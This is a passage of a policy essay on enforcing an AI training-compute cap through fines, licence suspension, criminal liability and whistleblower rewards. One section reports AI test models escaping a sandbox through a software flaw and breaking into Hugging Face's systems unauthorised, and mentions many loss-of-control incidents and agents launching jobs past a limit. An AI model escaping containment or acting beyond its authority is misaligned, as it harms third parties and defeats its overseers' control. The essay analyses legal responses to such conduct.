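Becker's analysis favours fines where they work, because a fine transfers money from the offender to the public, while prison takes away the offender's freedom and the public has to pay to keep him there. The case for prison applies when fines fail, either because the company cannot pay enough or because the fine does not fall on the person who made the decision. Suppose Hentzau's director gets a $20 million bonus for the model and leaves before the investigation starts. A fine on the company then costs him nothing, unless he still owns its shares.

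Unlike a fine, a prison sentence doesn't depend on what the offender can pay. With a 20 percent chance of conviction, the 20-year maximum in the Sanders-Casar bill gives an expected sentence of four years, and a five-year maximum gives one year. But if the research on certainty of punishment applies to directors, the longer sentence would deter them much less than four times as much, and the government might do more good by spending the cost of the extra 15 years' imprisonment on inspections.

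Withdrawing a licence works faster than either. If Ruritania licenses large data centres, the regulator can within days suspend Hentzau's permission to train models, and argue about guilt later. The suspension also stops any violation still under way. To avoid harming hospitals and other customers, the regulator could let the company keep running its existing models while forbidding it to train new ones.

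Dissolving a company can cost its owners more than any fine they could pay. A company with $6 billion of saleable assets might have a market value of $100 billion because investors expect large future profits, and closing it would destroy most of that value. If breaking the treaty would gain the owners $2 billion but carried a 20 percent chance of dissolution, their expected loss would be almost $20 billion, so the risk would not be worth taking if they believed the threat.

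Companies may not believe a threat of punishment severe enough to destroy them. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. Prosecutors have been wary of destroying large employers since then. A government that regarded its leading AI company as a national asset would be even more reluctant to destroy it.

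American states can already revoke the charters they grant to companies. In Delaware, where many large companies incorporate, the attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that the state has served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, a year after approving the company's restructuring. A subpoena is a much less severe step than asking a court to revoke a charter.

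If dissolution is the penalty for every breach, a company that has already exceeded the cap by two percent has no reason to stop before reaching three times the cap. Dissolution makes more sense if reserved for large, deliberate and concealed training runs. For lesser offences, a court could put the company on probation. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that a conviction can support orders to withdraw a model or to build a compliance programme under supervision.

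### Engineers and executives

Engineers are the easiest people to deter and often the least useful to punish. An engineer may get no more than her salary out of a $2 billion gain, so even a modest chance of a criminal record could persuade her to refuse to take part. But she may know only about her own project, and prosecutors need people like Anna Tarl as witnesses. The law could make engineers liable only if they knew the run was illegal, and protect those who report it.

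Without such limits, junior staff can become scapegoats. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes the case of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, whose conduct and state of mind fitted the ordinary definition of a crime. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was probably at fault, but she had not designed the car or decided how to test it.

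Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in the United States, an executive can be guilty of some offences without committing the act or knowing about it. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, president of a Buffalo drug company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs. He had no personal part in the shipments. The majority reasoned that consumers cannot check their own medicine, so the law may place the risk on people with a responsible share in the business.

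*United States v. Park* (1975) extended the principle to a much larger company. According to Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion for the Court, John Park ran Acme Markets, which had about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and found them again months later. Park knew about the problem but said he had delegated it to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction. According to Casebriefs' *United States v. Park*, an officer is liable if he could have prevented or promptly corrected the violation, but he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to do so.

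The doctrine suits AI companies because a chief executive can usually find out how much computation a project has used. But Park's fine was only $250, which helps explain why the courts accepted a conviction without proof of intent. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* notes that due process generally requires some personal blameworthiness, and that a responsible position alone is not enough. The doctrine has occasionally led to prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, over a salmonella outbreak.

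No American court is likely to allow a 20-year sentence on that basis. A statute could instead create two offences, a minor one for an officer who failed to prevent an illicit run and a serious one for an officer who knowingly ordered it.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Regulators must approve the people in the most senior jobs, and each firm must write down what each of them is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A separate criminal offence, with a maximum of seven years in prison, covers a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to collapse.

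In Ruritania, such a regime would require Hentzau to name one person responsible for adding up the compute used on each model. The director could no longer say that he thought the projects were separate and that the total was somebody else's job. If the company gave the post to a junior employee with no authority, the regulator could refuse to approve her.

### How often individuals pay

Individuals face penalties far less often than the law allows. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied settlements between federal prosecutors and companies from 2001 to 2014 and found that prosecutors charged individuals, mostly middle managers, in only about a third of cases. The figure covers only settlements, so it does not show how often executives escape punishment in general, but it suggests that companies often pay without any of their leaders facing trial.

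The British regime has also produced few public penalties. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer failure that locked customers out of their accounts. TSB itself had already been fined £48.65 million. Prosecutors do not appear to have used the offence of causing a bank to fail.

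Supporters of these rules can reply that penalties are rare because managers behave better when they know their name is on a form. This is plausible but hard to test, since banks were changing much else when the regime began. The numbers matter for an AI treaty because they affect p, the probability of punishment in Becker's formula. If a company has a 20 percent chance of being punished, and prosecutors charge individuals in a third of the cases they win against companies, the chance that anyone inside the company is punished is less than 7 percent.

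### Companies

American law makes it easy to convict a company for its employees' crimes. Under *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Thomas (2021), in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow*, describes the rule as covering virtually any crime by an employee. Hentzau could be guilty even if the director had disobeyed company policy.

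Prosecutors may also be able to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 at a time by presenting several smaller cheques together, and the bank had failed to report it. A federal appeals court allowed the jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. If one Hentzau team knew that the third project continued the second and the accounts department knew the total compute, a court that followed this case could treat the company as knowing both facts. Other courts have been reluctant to find criminal intent by combining pieces of knowledge that were innocent on their own.

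English law is narrower. According to Slabe, the prosecution must prove that a senior manager committed the offence while acting within their authority, so a company could benefit from leaving illegal decisions to less senior staff. Parliament has closed this gap for some crimes. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

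### Cloud providers and funders

A cloud provider that rented Hentzau 20,000 chips for its 43-day run would supply about 20.6 million chip-hours and, at $2 each, take in $41 million. If $10 million of that is profit and the chance of punishment is 20 percent, a penalty above $50 million would outweigh the profit. Deterring Hentzau, which hopes to gain $2 billion, would take a much larger penalty. The provider can also switch off the chips.

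Ordinary complicity law would seldom reach a computing provider. Just Security explains that an accomplice must consciously take part in the wrongdoing, not merely know about it, and that a conspirator must have agreed with others to commit the crime. A provider that noticed an unusually large job and asked no questions would probably escape liability. A better statute would give providers duties of their own, such as identifying customers, adding up linked jobs and reporting those that approach the cap. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm.

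Investors already lose money if a court fines or dissolves the company they own. It would be unfair to imprison them as well unless they knew what they were paying for, since the shareholders of a large company include pension savers who have never heard of the project. Laws against financing terrorism offer a model, because they punish people who provide money knowing or intending that someone will use it for a forbidden purpose. Under a similar rule, an investor who had read Hentzau's plan to split the run could be guilty.

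### Candour and timing

Heavy penalties may discourage companies from looking for their own mistakes. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed records of its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). If every such discovery led to a prosecution, a company's lawyers might advise it not to search. The law firm Clyde & Co praised OpenAI's openness in *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) and expects this kind of transparency to become more important.

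But voluntary disclosure has limits even without the threat of prison. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about incidents in which it lost control of its agents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Slabe cites two lawyers who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require the Hugging Face incident to be reported.

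Legislators could require companies to report breaches and reward them with leniency for doing so. American antitrust prosecutors have long promised immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, which gives each member a reason to report before the others do. An AI statute could reduce the penalty for a company that promptly reported an accidental breach and raise it for one that concealed it. The statute would have to deny leniency to companies that deliberately complete an illegal training run and then confess, because companies could otherwise plan to break the law and confess to get a lower penalty.

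The threat to safety research depends on what the law bans. Researchers often remove a model's safeguards to learn what it can do, and a statute against dangerous capabilities might cover that work. A cap on training would affect them less, because they can test existing models without a large new training run.

A harder objection is that punishment may come too late. If an illicit training run produces a system that nobody can control, a conviction years later will not undo the harm. A director who expects the model to put his company beyond any government's reach also has no reason to fear a trial afterwards, so only the chance of being stopped before the model is finished can deter him.

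Criminal law can intervene earlier by punishing attempts and the possession of unregistered chips. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also suggests endangerment offences for deploying AI systems without adequate controls, even if no harm follows, though it warns that broad offences could discourage innovation. Under the Model Penal Code, an attempt requires a "substantial step" towards the crime. The Code also gives a defence to a person who voluntarily abandons the plan, so Hentzau's staff would still have a reason to stop after the first few days.

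False declarations may be the most useful early offence. Suppose Ruritanian law requires companies to describe large projects to the agency ten days before they start. If Hentzau knowingly described one run as four unrelated projects, it would commit a crime more than three weeks before it crossed the cap, which would happen about two weeks into the run. In the United States, lying to a federal agency about an important fact already carries up to five years in prison. The penalty in an AI statute would have to reflect the size of the concealed run, since a company might treat a small paperwork fine as part of the model's cost.

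### When an AI agent acts without authorisation

All these rules assume that some person decided to break the law. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards, in an environment with one link to the outside world. On 9 July the models found a flaw in the software that controlled the link and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face's systems and carried out about 17,000 actions there, according to Cohen and colleagues. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and the California Attorney General says the company claims to have learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

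If an employee had done the same, both the employee and OpenAI could have faced charges. *Respondeat superior* does not cover this case because an algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state for the law to attribute to the company, as Oxford Law Blogs explained in 2019. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* adds that the doctrine applies only if the agent has acted wrongfully, which is hard to say of a system with no legal duties to violate.

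Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could argue that OpenAI was reckless under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet. But the Act punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage, so prosecutors would have to prove intentional access as well as recklessness. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its models contained. Above the Law compares OpenAI's test to removing a car's brakes for a crash test, and argues that it does not look like criminal recklessness.

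Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says a defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as substantially certain that the crime would occur. That is stricter than the Model Penal Code's definition. He expects later cases to be easier because companies now know that such incidents happen. In Britain, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in the law over whether recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be a crime.

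The main legal response so far has been civil. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state says OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, or $85 million if each of the 17,000 actions against Hugging Face counted instead. No court has ruled on the claims, and no prosecutor appears to have brought criminal charges.

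Legal scholars disagree about how to fill the gap. Gervais and Nay would focus on the decision to deploy the system. If a company knows that its agents pursue goals persistently and work around obstacles, releasing them into a risky setting without safeguards may be reckless, and deliberately avoiding tests may count as knowledge. Even so, they think civil and administrative penalties will often be more suitable. Ayres and Balkin (2024) would hold the people and companies that use AI to objective standards such as negligence, which don't require proof of intent. Diamantis, in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, would treat an algorithm's conduct as the company's own because the company controls and benefits from it.

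*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of fault, for developers whose agents create public harm or systemic risks. Slabe would reserve strict liability for civil claims and minor regulatory offences, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. He instead adapts the British fraud offence. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company's AI system caused serious harm, and the company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

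To enforce a training cap, Slabe's offence would need to treat computation above the cap as the harm itself. Suppose Hentzau tells its AI agents to improve a model over a long weekend, and they start extra training jobs that push the total above 10²⁵ FLOP. No person has knowingly exceeded the cap, and nobody has suffered any harm yet. Investigators would also need what *How to Count AIs* calls "thin" identification, meaning records that connect each job to the company or person responsible for the agent that started it.

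It is hard to decide which precautions are reasonable. OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by telling CBS News that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If all companies contain their agents badly, a jury may decide that bad containment is normal. For a training cap, the law can avoid much of this argument by specifying a minimum precaution. It could require the software that assigns jobs to chips to refuse any job that would take a model's total above the limit, and allow only a named officer to change that setting, using controls the agents cannot reach.

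## Do rewards bring insiders forward?

Anna Tarl risked her career and unvested shares by reporting Hentzau AI, and Ruritania offered her nothing in return. Several American agencies would have offered her a whistleblower reward, a payment for information that leads to a charge or a sanction. One American scheme helps to enforce a treaty on pollution from ships, so rewards for reporting a treaty crime have already been tried.

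### How the main schemes pay

Congress created the two best-known schemes in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the American stock market, runs one, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices futures and similar contracts, runs the other. Both regulators pay between 10 and 30 percent of the money they collect in a case, provided the sanctions exceed $1 million. If several informants help in one case, they share that percentage, according to the SEC's *FY25 Annual Whistleblower Report*.

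An informant usually cannot predict where in that range her award will fall. The CFTC has reduced this uncertainty for smaller cases. Since 16 October 2026 it has presumed that an informant will get the full 30 percent if that comes to no more than $5 million, which covers sanctions of up to about $16.7 million. She can lose the presumption by taking part in the violation, delaying her report unreasonably or interfering with the company's compliance system. The CFTC expects the rule to cover about 82 percent of successful claims, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026).

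Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to catch suppliers who were cheating the Union army. It lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government. The informant usually gets 15 to 25 percent of what the government recovers if the Justice Department takes over the case, and up to 30 percent if the department declines and she pursues it alone. An AI statute could not simply copy this law, because an illicit training run need not take money from the government.

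In October 2026 the Justice Department launched a different kind of scheme, the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program. It pays $10,000 to $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges over fraud in health care or federal benefits. The published terms contain no percentage, as Legal 500's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Program Paying Up To $30,000 For Tips* (2026) points out, although President Trump described the payment at the launch as an uncapped "1% commission" on the fraud uncovered. The department pays once it has unsealed the charges and does not require a conviction, a fine or any minimum loss. An informant can still apply for a larger award under another scheme.

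| Scheme | Reward | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|
| SEC and CFTC | 10–30% of sanctions collected | Sanctions above $1 million |
| False Claims Act | Usually 15–30% of the recovery | A settlement or judgment |
| Ship-pollution law | Up to half of the fine, if the court agrees | A conviction |
| Justice Department fraud programme (2026) | $10,000–30,000 | Unsealed criminal charges |

SEC whistleblower awards vary widely from year to year. The SEC awarded about $600 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, $255 million in 2024 and about $60 million in 2025. In fiscal 2026 it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to the National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus*. The average award was about $2.4 million per person. But the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of that fiscal year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC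 Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

The CFTC has been even less predictable. In fiscal 2025 it approved two awards totaling $4.6 million, down from $42 million the year before, although it received almost as many tips (Schmitt, *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*, 2026). In September 2026 it announced ten awards totaling more than $150 million. Two months later it awarded over $11 million to 14 people (Claims Journal, *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips*, 2026). Since its first award in 2014, the CFTC has paid more than $580 million in cases with $5.1 billion in sanctions (A&O Shearman, *CFTC Adopts 30 Percent Presumption For Smaller Whistleblower Awards*, 2026).

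A presentation published by the Environmental Law Institute (2019) put False Claims Act awards for 2017 at $392 million, or 11.5 percent of the $3.4 billion that the government recovered with informants' help. Private lawsuits under the act have become more common since then, and informants filed 979 in fiscal 2024, a record at the time.

A percentage reward also depends on how heavily the government fines companies. The SEC's civil penalties fell from $2.1 billion in fiscal 2024 to $343 million in fiscal 2026. Awards still rose in 2026, probably because many came from cases the SEC had won earlier. Someone who reports a company today has to guess how much the regulator will want to collect several years from now.

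### Paying for tips about a treaty crime

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, limits how much oil a ship may release into the sea. Oily water gathers at the bottom of the engine room, and the crew may pump it overboard only after a separator has removed nearly all the oil. Unloading the waste in port costs money, so some chief engineers fit a "magic pipe" that bypasses the separator, and then falsify the oil record book that the treaty requires them to keep.

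Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, MARPOL requires its member states to punish violations under their own law. The United States does so through the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (1980). The United States Code's *Violations* section makes it unlawful to violate the MARPOL Protocol, without restating the treaty as a list of crimes. The next section, *Penalties for violations*, makes a knowing violation a felony punishable by up to six years in prison. The court may also give up to half of the fine to the person whose information led to the conviction. MARPOL does not require states to offer such rewards.

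The false record book is often more useful to prosecutors than the dumping. If a Greek ship releases oil in the mid-Atlantic, Greece has the main right to prosecute. But if the ship then enters Baltimore and presents a false book, it commits that crime in an American port. An AI law could use the same approach. If Hentzau trained a model on chips in a country outside the treaty and left the run out of the compute register it files in Ruritania, Ruritanian prosecutors could charge it for the omission.

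Sailors are well placed to report because they see the pipe and can photograph it. In April 2014, crew members of the gas carrier *Marigola* approached Coast Guard inspectors in Tampa and showed them a video of one. Investigators found that senior crew had used it on numerous voyages, according to gCaptain's *Recent APPS Case Shows Importance of Whistleblowers*. The Center for Public Integrity reported that in a 2011 Baltimore case, an engineer handed over a phone with 300 pictures. The chief engineer later went to prison for three months for obstruction of justice, it reported.

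The largest award to a group came from the prosecution of the Overseas Shipholding Group, which paid $37 million in 2007. Twelve crew members received $437,500 each, or $5.25 million in total. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Stop Shipping Pollution*, American courts awarded about $33 million to 205 informants in 100 prosecutions between 1993 and 2017. The average award, about $161,000 per person, is close to twenty years' pay at an ordinary seaman's minimum basic wage, which is below $700 a month under international guidelines.

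Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018) credits informants with exposing about three quarters of the cases it reviewed. Whistleblower Network News and the National Whistleblower Center both campaign for rewards. The figure covers only ships that were caught, and there is no comparison with similar ships whose crews could not expect a reward. Still, rewards probably make some difference, because a sailor who reports his chief engineer may never get another job at sea, and few could afford that without some compensation.

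The scheme can reward sailors for delaying their reports, a flaw that would matter more for AI. Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* reports that some sailors have collected photographs and notes for months, while the dumping continued, before taking them to the Coast Guard at an American port. It also criticizes the law for giving judges no standards for setting awards. If Tarl's reward were a share of the fine, and the fine rose with the size of the run, she would earn more by waiting until the model was finished. An AI statute should reduce the award for each week of avoidable delay, perhaps after a short grace period for getting legal advice.

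### What researchers have found

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what moved past whistleblowers to report. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they filled in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

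At least 87 percent of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third had a grudge. Money played a part in 27 percent of cases, even though only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Money may have been the only motive for one of them, Harry Markopolos, the financial analyst who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud.

Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 percent suffered damage to their careers. These figures are ranges because Beri and Baker could not settle every case from public sources. Before reporting, at least 43 percent had feared retaliation, and at least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on their reports. For the latter group, a larger reward might matter less than evidence that the office acts on the reports it receives.

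The sample is small and includes only people who eventually succeeded in reporting. A study of people who stayed silent might find that many would have come forward for money. The lists also favour famous cases, which probably explains why only 13 percent of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits. Their data are much better evidence of what famous whistleblowers went through than of what a reward would change.

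To tell whether rewards bring insiders forward, we need to compare people who could expect a reward with people who could not. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, makes such a comparison. It identifies who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees there can often sue under the False Claims Act and collect a share of the money recovered.

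The gap is large, but health care differs from other industries in ways other than its rewards. A nurse may recognise a false bill more easily than a bank clerk recognises a false balance sheet. The study also covers only frauds that were detected. If health-care companies hid their frauds from auditors and journalists better than other companies did, employees' share of the discoveries would be higher even without rewards.

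In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied federal appeals court rulings that made False Claims Act lawsuits more rewarding for informants in the court's own region but not in others. After such rulings, informants filed more lawsuits. The government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the extra money had attracted mainly worthless claims, both shares should have fallen.

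Laboratory experiments give researchers more control but are less realistic. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo had participants play members of a firm that could break the law at the public's expense. They varied whether an employee who reported a violation would receive money and whether other people could express approval or disapproval. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely. Public judgment encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm, but discouraged it when the public did not. That could be a problem for a compute cap, because the harm from an oversized run is hard to see.

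Together, these studies make a good case that money brings more insiders forward, at least in fraud cases. None of them tested a reward on AI engineers, whose pay and legal risks are unusual. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, by Wu (2025), and described it as more theoretical than their own.

### False tips

People who want money may send in mistaken or invented tips. The SEC received about 26,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2026, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026), and paid 65 people. Awards can take years, so the tips and awards mostly concern different cases, but very few tips earn anything. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 criticism that the SEC had only 30 to 50 employees to sift tips. With that many staff, each employee would have to assess 520 to 870 tips a year at the 2026 volume.

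AI may make this worse, because anyone can now produce a detailed complaint in minutes. Jarvis (2026) reports that lawyers who represent whistleblowers already say AI is causing a surge of tips, though they think some of these tips may lead to compelling cases.

A false tip wastes an official's time, but it weakens the law only if the company is punished because of it. Suppose Hentzau faces a $10.5 billion penalty for breaking the cap and a 20 percent chance of paying it. The expected cost is $2.1 billion, slightly more than the $2 billion Hentzau would gain by breaking the cap. If false tips also create a 2 percent chance that Hentzau will pay when it has obeyed the cap, obeying has an expected cost of $210 million. Breaking the cap then adds only $1.89 billion to the expected cost, less than the $2 billion gain, so the penalty no longer deters Hentzau. Ruritania should therefore spend more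 on checking tips before it spends more on attracting them. Tips about training runs are easier to check because an agency can compare them with chip records and electricity bills.

### Conscience and internal reporting

If most whistleblowers act for moral reasons, offering them money might discourage reporting by making a duty seem like a poor business deal. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel's *The Incentives Matrix* (2010) found some support for this worry in survey experiments with American employees. When people already felt a strong moral duty to report, a reward could be unnecessary or even counterproductive. Butler and his colleagues found no substantial effect of this kind, and Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence as conflicting.

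Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 whistleblowers who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act and could expect large awards. Integrity, justice and altruism were still among their main reasons for coming forward. This is some evidence from outside the laboratory that rewards need not displace moral motives, although people may flatter themselves in interviews. A country worried about that effect could let informants decline the reward or give it to charity.

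Companies complain that rewards encourage employees to go to the government before managers can fix the problem. Most insiders seem to try their employer first. Among Kesselheim's interviewees, 18 of the 22 insiders had done so. The SEC reported in 2018 that about 83 percent of the insiders who had received its awards had raised their concerns internally. The share was lower in Beri and Baker's sample, where half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation and at least 83 percent of the final reports went outside.

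A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026) expects the new Justice Department programme, which offers rewards at the charging stage, to give employees a stronger reason to contact the government promptly, perhaps before the company knows of the problem. To protect internal reporting, the programme generally does not reward compliance officers, internal auditors and similar staff for what they learn through those roles until 120 days after they have raised it inside the company.

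A 120-day wait would be too long for AI. Hentzau's illegal run took 43 days, so a compliance officer who discovered it on the first day would have to wait until 77 days after it ended. For training runs, the waiting period should be a few days at most, or the law could let staff report to the company and the agency at the same time.

Badly written rules can also discourage internal reporting by accident. In April 2026 the US Treasury proposed rules for rewards in money-laundering and sanctions cases. Campaigners object in *Help Save the AML Whistleblower Program* (National Law Review, 2026) that informants would have to file a particular government form before telling their employer or a journalist. An employee who reported internally first, as her company's handbook told her to, could then lose her reward. They also object that the proposal excludes corporate compliance officers, who are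 often the first to notice suspicious payments.

### What an AI employee would gain or lose

Suppose Ruritania offers informants 20 percent of any fine. Tarl expects her report to lead to a $50 million fine, which would give her $10 million, but she thinks she has only a 10 percent chance of being paid because prosecutors may lose the case or someone else may have reported first. The reward is therefore worth $1 million to her on average. She also has $5 million in unvested shares and a 60 percent chance of losing them if Hentzau finds out who wrote the letter, which is an expected loss of $3 million. With these illustrative figures, she would need a moral reason worth about $2 million to send the letter.

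Ruritania could make her expected reward match her expected loss in any of three ways. It could raise the chance of payment from 10 to 30 percent, impose a fine of $150 million, or give her legal protection from retaliation, if that cut the risk to her shares from 60 to 20 percent. Even then, reporting would feel worse than an even trade, because the loss would come soon and the reward might take years.

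Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of fines than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, unless the fines are large enough to provide the extra incentive. They note that informants may be giving up well-paid careers in a close-knit industry. For the most sought-after researchers, no plausible percentage may be enough. Sam Altman has claimed that Meta offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and a one-in-ten chance of $10 million would hardly interest someone with such an offer.

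A reward could be a much stronger incentive for people with less to lose. A technician who installs chips in Hentzau's data centre may earn $100,000 a year and own no shares. If reporting carries a 60 percent chance of costing her a year's pay, her expected loss is $60,000, while the same reward is worth $1 million. Like the sailors, she can photograph what she sees, and she can count the racks in an undeclared building, though she probably cannot tell how many operations a training run has used. Rewards would therefore work especially well alongside an offence of holding unregistered chips.

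Rewards could instead be too large if fines are as high as deterrence requires. Deterring Hentzau would take a fine of about $8 billion, and a 20 percent reward would then be $1.6 billion. No engineer needs that much to come forward, and many voters would object to the payment. Capping rewards at perhaps $50 million per case would still leave a strong incentive. Beri and Baker explain that the reward must also stay well below the penalty. If a $60 million reward followed a $50 million fine, a company could break the law, have an employee report it, and share the $10 million difference.

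### The bill on smuggled chips

The proposal closest to AI enforcement is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it in April 2025. It would create a reward scheme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Informants would get 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their tips. The bill lapses if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

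The formula suits violations by large, solvent companies. In July 2025 the California software company Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million over exports of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university. An informant's share of such a sum would be $14 million to $42 million.

A reward paid as a share of collected fines works less well against smugglers, who often use shell companies with little money of their own. Hao Global, the Texas company in the first chip-smuggling conviction, had almost no assets. American law allows a civil penalty of twice the value of an illegal export, so the fine for its $160 million worth of chips could in theory have reached $320 million, and the reward $96 million. If the government had collected only $1 million of the fine, the informant would have received at most $300,000.

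### When there is no fine to share

Many of the penalties proposed for AI, such as prison sentences, raise no money, so they cannot fund a reward set at, say, 20 percent of the amount collected. If a court dissolves the company or has its model and hardware destroyed, as the American and British bills propose, the state may have little left to sell to fund a reward.

A reward set as a percentage of the fine would usually pay least for the most useful tips, which are those that arrive early enough to prevent a violation. If Tarl reports Hentzau on the tenth day and the agency stops the training run before it crosses the cap, there may be no completed offence and only a small fine, or none. If she waits until the model is finished, the fine could be enormous, so she would have a financial incentive to let the violation happen.

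A fixed award avoids this. Suppose the law promises $10 million for information that stops or proves a serious breach:

| What follows Tarl's report | 20% of the fine | Fixed award of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hentzau pays a $50 million fine after five years | $10 million, after five years | $10 million |
| The director goes to prison and nobody pays a fine | Nothing | $10 million |
| Hentzau goes bankrupt owing the $50 million fine | 20% of whatever the state recovers | $10 million |
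| The agency stops the run before it reaches the cap | Nothing, or very little | $10 million |

The law could set the award by the number of chips or the size of the planned run, which would keep some link to the seriousness of the offence. Awards for small violations should be much lower, since a $10 million award for a breach with a $1 million fine would encourage collusion, just as an excessive percentage would.

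Fixed awards need another source of money when there is no fine. The US Treasury has committed $25 million to the new Justice Department programme, enough for 833 awards of $30,000 but only two of $10 million. An AI treaty might need very few awards, perhaps fewer than one a year, so governments could fund them through a small fee on licensed data centres. They would have to set the money aside in advance, because engineers are unlikely to trust a promise that depends on next year's budget.

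The date of payment matters as well as the amount. The Justice Department scheme pays at the charging stage so that informants can be more certain when they will be paid and how much. An AI scheme could pay part of the award even earlier, when inspectors confirm the breach or suspend the company's licence. If Tarl's chance of payment rose to 60 percent, an award of $5 million would match her expected loss, whereas at 10 percent the award would have to be $30 million.

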